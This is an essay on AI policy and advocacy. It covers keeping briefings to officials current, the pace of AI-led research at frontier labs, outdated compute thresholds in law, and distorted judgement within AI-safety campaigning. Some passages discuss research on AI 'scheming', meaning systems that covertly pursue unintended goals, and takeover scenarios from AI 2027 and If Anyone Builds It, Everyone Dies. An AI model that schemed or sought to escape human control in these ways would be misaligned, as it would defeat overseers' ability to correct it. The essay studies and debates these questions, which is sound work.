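Much of the case for regulating AI doesn't depend on recent news. In 2024, as now, competition pushed developers to hurry, and nobody could withdraw a model once its weights were public. García Martínez advises briefers not to build topical events into their core arguments, because questions about them tend to be short-lived. As a rule of thumb, García Martínez suggests keeping about 80% of a pitch the same and using the rest to try out new material. García Martínez also recommends looking out for new studies, but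 only to keep the examples fresh.

Of the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' surveys, 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years. If they were right, a monthly briefing on frontier models would have been wasted on most of them.

How current someone's knowledge of AI needs to be depends on the decision they are making. A lawyer drafting whistleblower protections can work mostly from employment law and barely needs to know what the latest model can do. An official setting the threshold at which companies must report a dangerous ability needs test results from the last few months.

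### A briefing note from February 2026

Suppose an adviser wrote a note on AI for a minister in February 2026. In September, the minister rereads it to decide whether frontier developers should have to report how much of their research is done by AI. The note is invented, but a reasonable adviser could have written every sentence in it.

| Sentence in the February note | Position in September |
|---|---|
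| "People lead almost all the research at frontier developers." | Wrong for at least one developer |
| "The length of task that AI can complete alone doubles about every seven months." | Too slow; about every four months |
| "AI gives novices no real help with laboratory biology." | Based on models more than a year old |
| "Most evidence on AI-led research comes from what companies choose to publish." | Still right |

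The sentence about who leads the research would do the most damage, because the minister would conclude that there was little to report. The sentence was accurate in February, at least for Anthropic. The adviser couldn't have looked up the figure, because Anthropic didn't publish its estimates for both months until September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. But there were earlier signs of change. In another internal test, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

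The 26% figure covers work in which Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude, its own model, rate how far AI had automated them.

The 26% figure also doesn't mean that research went 26% faster. Anthropic's August risk report described the speedup from AI assistance as significant but less than a doubling, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Experts disagree about how productivity gains translate into faster overall progress. In the spring, Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually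 made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guessed that people working about five times as fast would be enough.

An adviser could have caught the mistake about doubling times in February. Data public by the previous October showed that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% reliability had grown from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025. That is at least a threefold increase in seven months, or a doubling about every four and a half months. From February to September, task length would double with a seven-month doubling time, but grow about 3.4 times with a four-month one.

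The sentence about biology was too strong from the start. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks, but a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. The models were also more than six months old when the results came out, and more than a year old by September. Laboratory work takes time, so the delay isn't a fault in the trial, but a minister can't use the result as evidence about the newest models.

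The last sentence is still accurate. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned in January that evidence on this subject depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic's September figures are much better than what the minister had before, but they are another voluntary release.

The adviser could have prevented most of the trouble by putting dates in the sentences. "In a trial of 153 novices, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference" will still be true when newer models come out. The minister can see how old the models are and ask whether anything newer is available.

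### How old assumptions get into law

An outdated law is harder to discard than an outdated note to a minister, because it stays in force until someone amends it. *Position* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technical research of the time, and found that many requirements assumed tools that researchers had not yet developed.

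The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but for many of the risks no evaluation existed. A 2023 US executive order required companies to report when they were training very large models, but the government had no way to check whether a company was doing so. Chinese rules required companies to steer their recommendation algorithms towards "mainstream values", while researchers kept finding ways round the methods for giving models particular values.

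These laws were ahead of the research, which isn't always a mistake, because a legal duty to evaluate models gives companies a reason to pay for better evaluations. But Reuel and colleagues warn that a badly designed requirement can burden researchers without making anything safer, and can favour large companies, which can most easily afford to comply.

Laws can also fall behind. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each token, or word fragment, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

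6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁵

The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, published in April 2021 before ChatGPT existed, had no such threshold. Negotiators agreed on the number in December 2023, and the Council of the EU gave the Act its final approval in May 2024. At that time, developers made models more capable mainly by training them with more computing power, so the amount used was a reasonable guide to how dangerous a model might be.

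That changed before the duties took effect in August 2025. Developers had begun to train "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Bengio and colleagues explain that these models gain ability by using more computing power while they answer, which the threshold doesn't count. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's improvements came largely without larger training runs. So a model just below the threshold can now be more capable than a 2023 model well above it.

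The threshold still has advantages. A company can calculate roughly how much computing power a model will need before training starts, but it can't test the model's abilities until later. Test scores also go out of date even faster. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% in January 2025 to about 25% by October. A law covering models that scored above 20% would have applied to none of them in January and to the leading ones by autumn.

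The Act also lets the Commission change the threshold without a new law and decide that a model below it poses a systemic risk. An adviser who wants the Act to work as intended can therefore look for capable models below the threshold and send the Commission evidence about them.

### Updates between yearly reports

The International AI Safety Report had a similar problem. Its first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio explains that publishing once a year was too slow because the field could change significantly within months or even weeks.

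The writing team therefore published two shorter updates in between. The first, on 15 October 2025, covered what AI could do and what that meant for the risks. The second, on 25 November, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

There were other reasons besides test scores. During 2025, the share of a set of real software vulnerabilities that the best models reproduced at the first attempt rose from under 10% to almost 30%. A government that planned its cyber defences using the January edition would have underestimated attackers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl also worried that people get used to new abilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast things are changing. A dated series of reports helps because anyone can go back and see what seemed remarkable a year ago.

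The updates were short because they covered only the areas that had changed most, and an individual adviser can limit a note in the same way. Each section of the 2026 edition lists what has changed since the previous edition and where evidence is missing. An adviser can cover both in a few lines of a two-page note.

### Choosing which facts to track

An adviser should start with the decision and write down the few facts it depends on. A quick way to test whether a fact belongs on the list is to imagine that it is badly wrong. If the advice would stay the same, the adviser can stop following that subject.

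Each remaining fact needs a date and a source. The date should be that of the measurement, which may be long before publication. The source should be whoever made the measurement, because a newspaper or newsletter may have left out a condition that matters.

The adviser should also distinguish what AI can do from what people use it for. Models could troubleshoot virology protocols at expert level by 2025, but that doesn't show how many people had tried to use them for a weapon, or whether a novice could follow the instructions. Looking only at AI's effects can also mislead, because models kept improving in 2025 while AI had little effect on total employment.

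The right time to check a fact again depends on how fast it is changing and how far it is from the point where the advice would change. For something that grows at a steady rate, the time left is roughly

doubling time × log₂(critical value ÷ current value)

As an invented example, suppose a proposed rule should apply once AI can complete a 40-hour task alone, and the best models can now manage 10 hours. The task length has to double twice, which takes eight months if it doubles every four months and 14 months if it doubles every seven. The pace may change again, so the adviser should check the models' progress after about four months rather than wait eight.

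Finally, the adviser should write down in advance what would change the advice. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away each new result. For the minister's decision about reporting AI-led research, the record in September might look like this:

| Fact | Date it describes | Source | Next check | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | August 2026 | Anthropic | December 2026 | Outside evaluators find a much lower share |
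| None of that work was fully autonomous | August 2026 | Anthropic | December 2026 | Any important part becomes fully autonomous |
| Companies decide for themselves what to publish on this | January 2026 | CSET | When a relevant bill passes | A law already requires the figures |

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to monitor measures like these. If it does, the adviser should replace the company's figure with the evaluators' figure. The record takes perhaps an hour to write and a few minutes to update, which is much less time than reading the news for an hour every day.

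### Using summaries without relying on them

Nobody can read all the research. arXiv, the website where most AI researchers post their papers before peer review, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, 2026). On 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month. It still received a record 42,152 that month (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026).

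Skimming October's submissions at one minute per abstract would take about 700 hours, more than four people's full-time work for a month. An AI adviser could skip the many papers about physics or mathematics, but submissions in the site's main AI category have grown more than sixfold since 2024, while other categories have roughly doubled, according to 闻乐 (2026). Some of the growth comes from thin papers and from single studies that researchers have split into several. Important evidence is also often missing from the site because companies publish much of it on their own web pages.

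Because the field changes so quickly, everyone needs summaries. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter assumes no technical background and links to the original documents. For example, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered new models from three companies and linked to OpenAI's announcement. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) covers a longer period and grades the previous year's predictions, so readers can judge how good the forecasts have been. Benaich also invests in AI companies, which could make the report more optimistic about them.

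Summaries are good for learning that something has happened. Before using a figure in advice, an adviser should open the original and check the date, what exactly the researchers measured and who paid for the work. It also helps to check whether two summaries are independent. If both took a number from the same press release, the second adds no evidence.

AI can summarise hundreds of papers in minutes, and an adviser who refuses to use it will miss things. But it can also invent sources. By July 2026, researchers who posted a paper on arXiv with unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risked a year's suspension from the site (CERN Courier, 2026). The site had already tightened its rules on computer science review articles because AI made them so quick to write, according to 404 Media. So an adviser who relies on a review article may be reading an AI summary without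 knowing it.

The safest way to use AI is to have it find the passage that supports each claim, and then to read that passage in the original. For a long summary, the adviser can check every claim that the decision depends on and a random sample of the others. Even if 20 randomly chosen claims are all correct, as many as 14% of the rest could still be wrong, at 95% confidence.

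## Keeping a community's judgement sound while it campaigns

Checking sources protects an adviser against individual mistakes, but it does little against a mistake that all the adviser's colleagues share. Campaigning may make shared mistakes more likely. A campaigning group may start choosing arguments because they persuade people, attract recruits who trust its conclusions without checking them, and treat doubters as disloyal. If the group is wrong about something important, there may be nobody in it who can notice. *Truthseeking is the ground in which other principles* says that someone without enough contact with reality "might as well be pushing buttons at random".

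A campaigning group might err by exaggerating the risk, or by playing it down for so long that its members come to believe the milder version. Most of the evidence on this is argument and observation. Nobody has measured whether people who campaign on AI reason worse than other people, or than they did before they started.

### How campaigning can distort judgement

An organiser running an introductory course on AI risk wants people to stay and help. If a weak argument persuades more students than a sound one, the organiser has a reason to keep using it and may never learn that it is weak. One easy mistake is to quote researchers' average estimate of the risk without mentioning how widely they disagree. Testing messages adds to the pressure, because the tests measure how persuasive a message is without checking whether it is true. Newcomers also seem the easiest to persuade, as they were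 at Soares's Harvard talk. An outsider could check for this problem by looking for arguments that stay in use long after critics have answered them, and for talks that never mention opposing evidence.

Groups also select for people who agree with them. Suppose 100 students hear the case for extinction risk, and only the 30 who find it convincing join. A newcomer finds that everyone agrees and may take this as strong evidence, although most people who heard the argument rejected it. Some of the 30 probably joined because they trusted the speaker, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond the speaker's judgement. Hiring can narrow the group further. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for a research team, saying that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than a stranger. Signs of this selection would be staff who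 all came through the same few programmes, and members who can state the group's conclusion but not the best objection to it.

Research can suffer in the same way. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers who had grown close to their animals wrote down the most impressive signs and didn't check whether these could have occurred by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with one chimp, he found that its trainers had been prompting it without realising. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, want better experiments because they take the danger from AI seriously. Badly controlled experiments are no more convincing now that the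 break-ins of 2026 have made that danger harder to doubt.

Members who have doubts may keep quiet for fear of losing friends or work. Outsiders might notice that people voice criticism only after they leave, or that critics get replies about whose side they are on. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he recalls a feeling on Twitter afterwards that "we should be uniting rather than disagreeing". He thought this was a bad direction to take.

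Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote that reply, had thought MacAskill was broadly content with the way AI was going. MacAskill's review had called the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI "enormously important", but Bensinger hardly noticed the line and took it mainly as a way for MacAskill to signal that he was also worried, so that his criticism would carry more weight. When Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, objected, Bensinger admitted he had been overconfident, though he still thought MacAskill had been cagey. The mistake came to light because Bensinger and Shlegeris argued it out and then published the exchange.

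Researchers who may want a grant also have a reason not to attack the funder's favourite ideas, even if nobody at the funder would mind. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Outsiders could check whether research topics change with one funder's interests, and whether grantees who criticise companies and governments ever criticise the funder. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the same article disclosed. The article criticised the field's reliance on a small circle of donors, so the funder evidently tolerates some criticism.

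AI companies have similar problems and more money at stake. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

Some people in the field think that advocacy nearly always goes with poor reasoning. They worry especially about young people who spend their first years persuading others of ideas they have barely had time to question. They also fear that each small exaggeration for a good cause makes the next one easier. This may well be true of many campaigns, but staying out of politics doesn't guarantee good judgement either, since the people who overrated the apes weren't campaigning.

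### Two disputes over well-known works

In spring 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. That June a blogger called titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, which argued that little evidence supported the forecasts behind the story. The forecasts depended heavily on assuming that the length of task AI can complete would grow faster than exponentially.

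Eli Lifland, who worked on those forecasts, checked titotal's draft for factual errors, accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. The project paid titotal $500. Lifland still thought the exercise was worthwhile, and *The practical value of flawed models* also praises the critique while defending the use of imperfect models.

Lifland also considered adding a prominent warning that the forecast relied on guesses as well as data, but hesitated because general readers might then dismiss it altogether. Lifland admitted that this could be motivated reasoning. Anyone who has to persuade the public will face the same temptation to leave out such warnings.

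In AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland says that the title also caused trouble because many readers fixed on the year 2027. The team considered 2027 one of the most likely years for AI to start automating all human work. But when the story came out, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and Lifland expected it later. By the time of the interview, Kokotajlo's date had moved to about 2030. The project keeps its latest forecasts online, so anyone can follow the changes. AI has advanced quickly and 2027 may turn out to be close, but that wouldn't show that the original model was a good basis for the date.

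The dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is harder to settle, because the two sides disagree about what the book's argument needs. Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, from September 2025, complains that the book barely defends its claim that AI will leap from below human level to far above it. If progress is gradual, people can learn from their failures with weaker systems. Collier also notes that the book gives the fact that developers grow AI from data as a reason to expect alien goals, yet Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would design AI by hand. To Collier this makes the thesis look "selectively permeable to evidence". Collier also worries about superintelligence, and saw a temptation in the field to welcome any book that drew attention to AI risk, but resisted that temptation because different accounts of the danger call for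 different policies.

*Contra Collier on IABIED* replies that the argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. The book's scenario deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until after humans have lost power. People would still get only one attempt at controlling the first AI able to take over the world, just as they might get only one attempt at deflecting an asteroid, however much they already knew about spacecraft. This seems right, but it doesn't show how much practice on weaker systems would improve the odds of that one attempt succeeding. Disaster could be nearly certain or only quite likely, depending on those odds.

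Other reviewers also thought the book was too certain. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, concludes that the book proves "a fair bit less than what it states". Lawfare's reviewer calls the central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and fears that readers will despair or neglect easier measures that would each help a bit.

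The title does seem to claim more than the book proves. Still, the community produced many harsh reviews of its best-known book, which is a fairly good sign that it does not punish all doubt. The reviews are weaker evidence that junior staff can voice doubts safely, because they have more to lose than a magazine reviewer or a famous philosopher.

### Candour and emphasis

When Scott Alexander was making grants for AI safety, he asked MIRI why he should fund it instead of groups with better credentials. He recalls in *Book Review* that MIRI answered "moral clarity". The review describes most people in the field, including Alexander, as uncertain and confused. It is easier to persuade people with a clear message than a confused one, but people in the field disagree about how far they may simplify what they believe.

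Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour argue that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the motive. They had met many people who privately wanted all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly backed milder policies that seemed achievable. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that hardly anyone shared their view. By their account, each person who softens the message makes it harder for the next person to be frank.

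The most popular reply to their post points out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. It also objects to the word "lying", since most people would call this kind of silence misleading at worst.

Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, adds the practical argument that listeners can tell when a speaker is holding something back. SB 1047, a California bill that Soares describes as more or less requiring annual safety reports from AI companies, made little sense as a response to possible extinction, so politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a new industry. Soares also reports that five of the seven national security professionals asked to endorse the book praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials asked declined to comment, and some praised it only in private.

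The signatures that ControlAI collected in Britain support Soares more strongly. Alfour (2026) says in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that these signatures disproved the advice the group had been given to stick to "current issues". But most of the signatories had a long private briefing, which a television audience doesn't get.

A speaker can be frank without treating disputed claims as obvious or using the most alarming words available. A commenter on Soares's post recommends stating concerns plainly while making clear which of them the listener may reasonably question. Transformer's *Book Review* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for describing their policies in the most shocking way possible, by talking about bombing data centres, even though, it argues, all international agreements rest implicitly on the threat of force.

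### A researcher on television

Suppose a researcher puts the risk of extinction from AI above 10%, as Evan Hubinger has done publicly, and a television presenter asks how worried people should be about that risk. If the researcher talks only about terrorists using chatbots, viewers will conclude that the researcher isn't very worried about extinction. Leahy and Alfour would call that answer a lie. The minimum-wage argument doesn't excuse it, because it allows people to campaign for their second choice only if they don't conceal their first.

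If a presenter asks a researcher what the government should do this year, the researcher can honestly answer that companies should have to report serious incidents. Nobody would mistake this for a full account of the researcher's fears. Choosing what to emphasise is ordinary communication unless it leaves the audience with a false belief about something they asked or would obviously want to know. In a long interview about job losses where the presenter never raises extinction, one sentence about the researcher's fear of it would be enough to prevent that.

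The same standard rules out exaggeration. A researcher who believes the risk is 10% but says AI will kill everyone misleads viewers just as badly, even if the claim prompts more of them to write to their legislators.

A number given honestly can also mislead. When a researcher says "10%" to colleagues, they understand that it is a personal judgement, not a calculation from past cases, and that other well-informed people would say 1% or 40%. They also know, or can ask, whether it covers ten years or a century, whether it assumes that governments do nothing, and whether it includes futures in which people survive but lose control. Viewers don't have this context, so some will assume the figure comes from data, like a 10% chance of rain, and others will conclude that things will almost certainly be fine. If four researchers from the same office all say 10%, viewers may count four separate findings,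 although the researchers may have reached the number by talking to each other.

The researcher could instead say, in about 15 seconds, that they think the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is more than one in ten, that many experts think it is far lower, and that nobody can measure it. This is better than urging people to worry "even if the chance is tiny", which misstates the researcher's view and reminds many listeners of arguments they have learned to ignore.

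### When the most optimistic person acts

A community can also do harm when most of its members judge well. Suppose several campaign groups each consider running the same shocking advertisement, and any of them could run it alone. Most think it would do more harm than good, but the group most optimistic about it goes ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this can happen even if everyone means well and nobody is biased, because the more people estimate the value of an action, the more likely it is that at least one of them greatly overestimates it.

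In their model, each group's estimate is the true value of the action plus a random error. Say the advertisement's true value is −1, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single group then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the advertisement to be worth running. If N groups decide separately, the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ:

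| Groups able to act | Chance that someone runs the advertisement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The groups can protect themselves by requiring a higher estimate of an idea's value before they act on it. If good and bad ideas are equally common, a group that alone can act should go ahead whenever its estimate is above 0. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that with two groups, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four groups, about 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also stresses that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the problem. Few campaigners can put a number on an idea, but they can ask why nobody else has tried it and talk to those who decided against it.

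Such conversations help only if people have thought for themselves. The formula assumes that each group makes its own mistakes. If all the groups made exactly the same mistake, the chance of a bad advertisement would stay at 16% however many groups there were, but asking the others would be useless. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people "comply in action, defy in thought", which means arguing for their own view while letting the group decide whether to act.

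*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that dissidents have often been right. It points out that more conformity might not have improved history even according to Bostrom and colleagues, who discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a case in which acting alone did good. People already have many reasons to conform, including their jobs and friendships. An AI company employee who waited for every colleague to agree before warning the public would probably never give the warning.

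The argument for holding back is strongest when an action is hard to undo and many others with the same goal could have taken it but chose not to. Publishing a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon is a clear example. The argument is weaker for criticising a popular book, because others can reply.

### Safeguards and their costs

An organisation can assign risk estimation and campaigning to different people, with separate managers and budgets, so that a researcher who finds a lower risk doesn't endanger their own job. A small group may not be able to afford the extra staff, and the separation can keep the people who know most out of public debate. A cheaper version lets researchers speak in public but gives campaign staff no say over their results.

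People can also publish in advance what would change their minds. Soares had advised the drafters of SB 1047 to be more explicit about extinction. One of them took the bill's failure as proof that this advice was wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought the mildness was the problem, but later accepted that the episode couldn't settle the matter, since each of them had found a way to fit it to their existing view. Written predictions would have made it harder to do that. A campaigner might write, "If fewer than five of the next 50 legislators we brief will sign, I'll accept that the word 'extinction' is losing us support." But opponents can quote every failed prediction and present every revision as a retreat.

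A campaign can also pay outside critics. titotal received the $500 only after doing the work, so a campaign that wants an equally thorough review before publication should expect to pay more and wait several weeks. Critics who hope for another commission may go easy, so the campaign should agree the fee beforehand and leave the critic free to publish. It will also have to tolerate some rudeness. Zvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance but objected to the word "bad" in the critique's title. A politer title might have persuaded more readers, but a group that listens only to polite critics will miss some good criticism.

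Disclosing conflicts of interest takes a sentence or two, as in the evaluation of ControlAI by its allies. Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, and it may lead readers to dismiss sound work. But readers who discover an undisclosed tie will trust the group even less.

Introductory courses can teach the best counterarguments, for example by assigning Collier's review along with the book. Students could then summarise the review in a way that Collier would accept as fair. Even experienced people can fail at this, as Bensinger did with MacAskill. Shlegeris asked AI models to compare Bensinger's summary with MacAskill's review, and they also rated it unfair, so students could use the same method as a quick first check on their own summaries. This takes time that the group could spend on campaigning, and some students will find the counterarguments convincing and leave, which an organiser whose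 funder counts recruits will have to report as a loss.

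## Checking whether warnings speed up AI or bring the wrong rules

A group can reason carefully, warn people honestly and still raise the risk, because it can't control what they do with the warning. An investor who hears that AI will be immensely powerful may put money into it. A legislator who hears that AI is dangerous may vote for a law on deepfakes and consider the problem solved. Campaigners who count only views and signatures would record both outcomes as successes.

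### How early warnings helped to start AI companies

The best evidence that warnings can speed up AI comes from the founding of today's leading AI companies. In 2010 Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, then a London start-up, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel became its first major investor, and Google bought the company in 2014, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a *New York Times* profile. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision to start OpenAI".

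Altman's writing from 2015 helps explain how a warning can lead someone to start an AI company. In February he wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a May email, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so he thought "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

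Musk gave a similar account when he testified in spring 2026. He said he had wanted a "counterpoint" to Google (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*, 2026). He also said that OpenAI traced back to Google's co-founder Larry Page calling him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). Some of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more safety-conscious (Scott Alexander, *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*).

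OpenAI's founders accepted the warnings that AI was dangerous, but they also believed that nobody could stop it, so they concluded that they should build it before someone worse did. A campaigner who calls AI both deadly and inevitable gives talented listeners the same reason to help build it.

The founders also heard objections early on. Three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the court documents told Musk that making AI open source "may increase the risk to the world". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, replied that OpenAI could share less as AI got closer, but that sharing everything was good for recruitment in the meantime. An email that OpenAI has published shows that Altman had wanted a safeguard in the bylaws, requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule could delay a release, but it would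 not restrain rivals that OpenAI's success might attract. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026).

Nobody knows how much sooner AI arrived as a result. The economist Tyler Cowen, in *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), quotes a LessWrong post by Habryka and Ben Pace, who thought people worried about AI had played a substantial role in founding all three companies and had probably made powerful AI arrive much sooner. Habryka and Pace were also quite uncertain whether the world would be better without the companies. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) goes further and calls people who warn of extinction some of the industry's biggest champions. That description fits Altman and Musk much better than Yudkowsky, who wants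 to shut down every AI company.

DeepMind already existed when Yudkowsky made the introduction, and might have found another investor. Altman may also have given Yudkowsky too much credit. But few investors or scientists took human-level AI seriously in 2010, so one introduction could have mattered a great deal. If early writers are to blame for the companies, they also deserve credit for the field of people who were studying the danger before ChatGPT came out. The early writers probably did speed up AI, but it is hard to say whether that effect was larger than their effect on the study of its dangers.

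### Whether governments will race

The usual reply is that AI no longer needs the publicity. This is convincing when applied to investors, who can see the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI and will hardly change how much they invest because of one more warning about superintelligence.

Governments are a harder case because they have armies and intelligence agencies as well as budgets. In a 2023 post, *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative*, the AI risk campaigner Mikhail Samin argued that intelligence agencies would hear claims about what AI can do ten times louder than claims about its dangers. If a campaigner asks for controls on computing power to keep criminals from getting a model that can hack almost anything, an intelligence official might conclude that the agency should get one first.

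Cowen similarly argued that the national security establishment "owns" existential risk, much as voters associate some issues with one political party. He predicted that talk of doom would therefore put national security officials in charge of AI. This has partly come true in the United States, where the National Security Agency led the design of the framework for testing models before release, though the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model would probably have drawn the agency in even without such talk. Early access to models isn't necessarily a step in a race, since it can also help officials delay a dangerous release.

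Marcus blames the warnings more directly in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. He argues that when "doomers" announced that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to think the nation's survival depended on these models. He suggests that this may partly explain why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took such a hard line with Anthropic over limits on military use.

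The Pentagon wants AI on its own terms. By September 2026 it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. But its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings of extinction that month as a "doom loop". Samin could reply that Michael took from the warnings that AI is powerful and ignored the danger. It seems at least as likely that the Pentagon wants AI because it already finds the technology useful.

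Products also explain the other examples fairly well. A commenter under Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* blames the AI safety community for creating the race, and mentions a Peking University professor who had told a Communist Party conference that China must commit fully to beating the United States to human-level AI. But the commenter also says that ChatGPT was a compelling reason to invest heavily in AI. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, blames companies' hype for policymakers' belief that human-level AI was close. When President Trump announced the Stargate data-centre project in January 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank stood beside him.

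However, a useful product shows a defence minister only what AI can do now. A warning may also include the claim that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a passage about *AI 2027* in which decision-makers believe they must keep developing AI or "catastrophically lose to China". The story presents this belief as a route to disaster, but an official could read it as advice. Companies and independent experts spread the idea too. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified at Musk's trial that the first company to build human-level AI would have a very big advantage. So campaigners are adding to a message that governments already hear, though perhaps less often than they hear about chatbots and productivity.

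Campaigners can reduce this danger by saying that nobody could control superintelligence, including the government that built it. A country gains nothing by being the first to build something that would destroy it. Campaigners could also ask participants in their message tests whether they want their own government to build superintelligence first. If participants who read the message say yes more often than the control group, the campaign should rewrite the message. Military officers and civil servants would be better test subjects than the general public, even if the campaign could recruit only a few dozen.

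### Warnings as marketing

If warnings attract money, companies have a reason to issue them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that OpenAI and others revived the term "artificial general intelligence" and made it central to their marketing. It notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft defined the term as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, a definition that has little to do with science or safety.

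An opinion piece in The Daily Wire repeated the charge in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It called the episode an "op" to promote Anthropic's product and bring in regulation that would eliminate competitors. As evidence, it pointed out that staff at three groups campaigning on AI had shared Coxon's post within 15 minutes. All three groups or their affiliates had received grants, totaling about $5 million, from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic.

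The grants are a conflict of interest, but they are weak evidence of a plan. People who campaign on AI for a living would quickly share a post like that whoever paid them. The publicity was also dangerous for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, demanded a halt to the sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims. The Daily Wire fairly points out that Coxon might still own shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But he accused both companies and raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving AI models, which someone trying to increase either company's share price would be unlikely to do.

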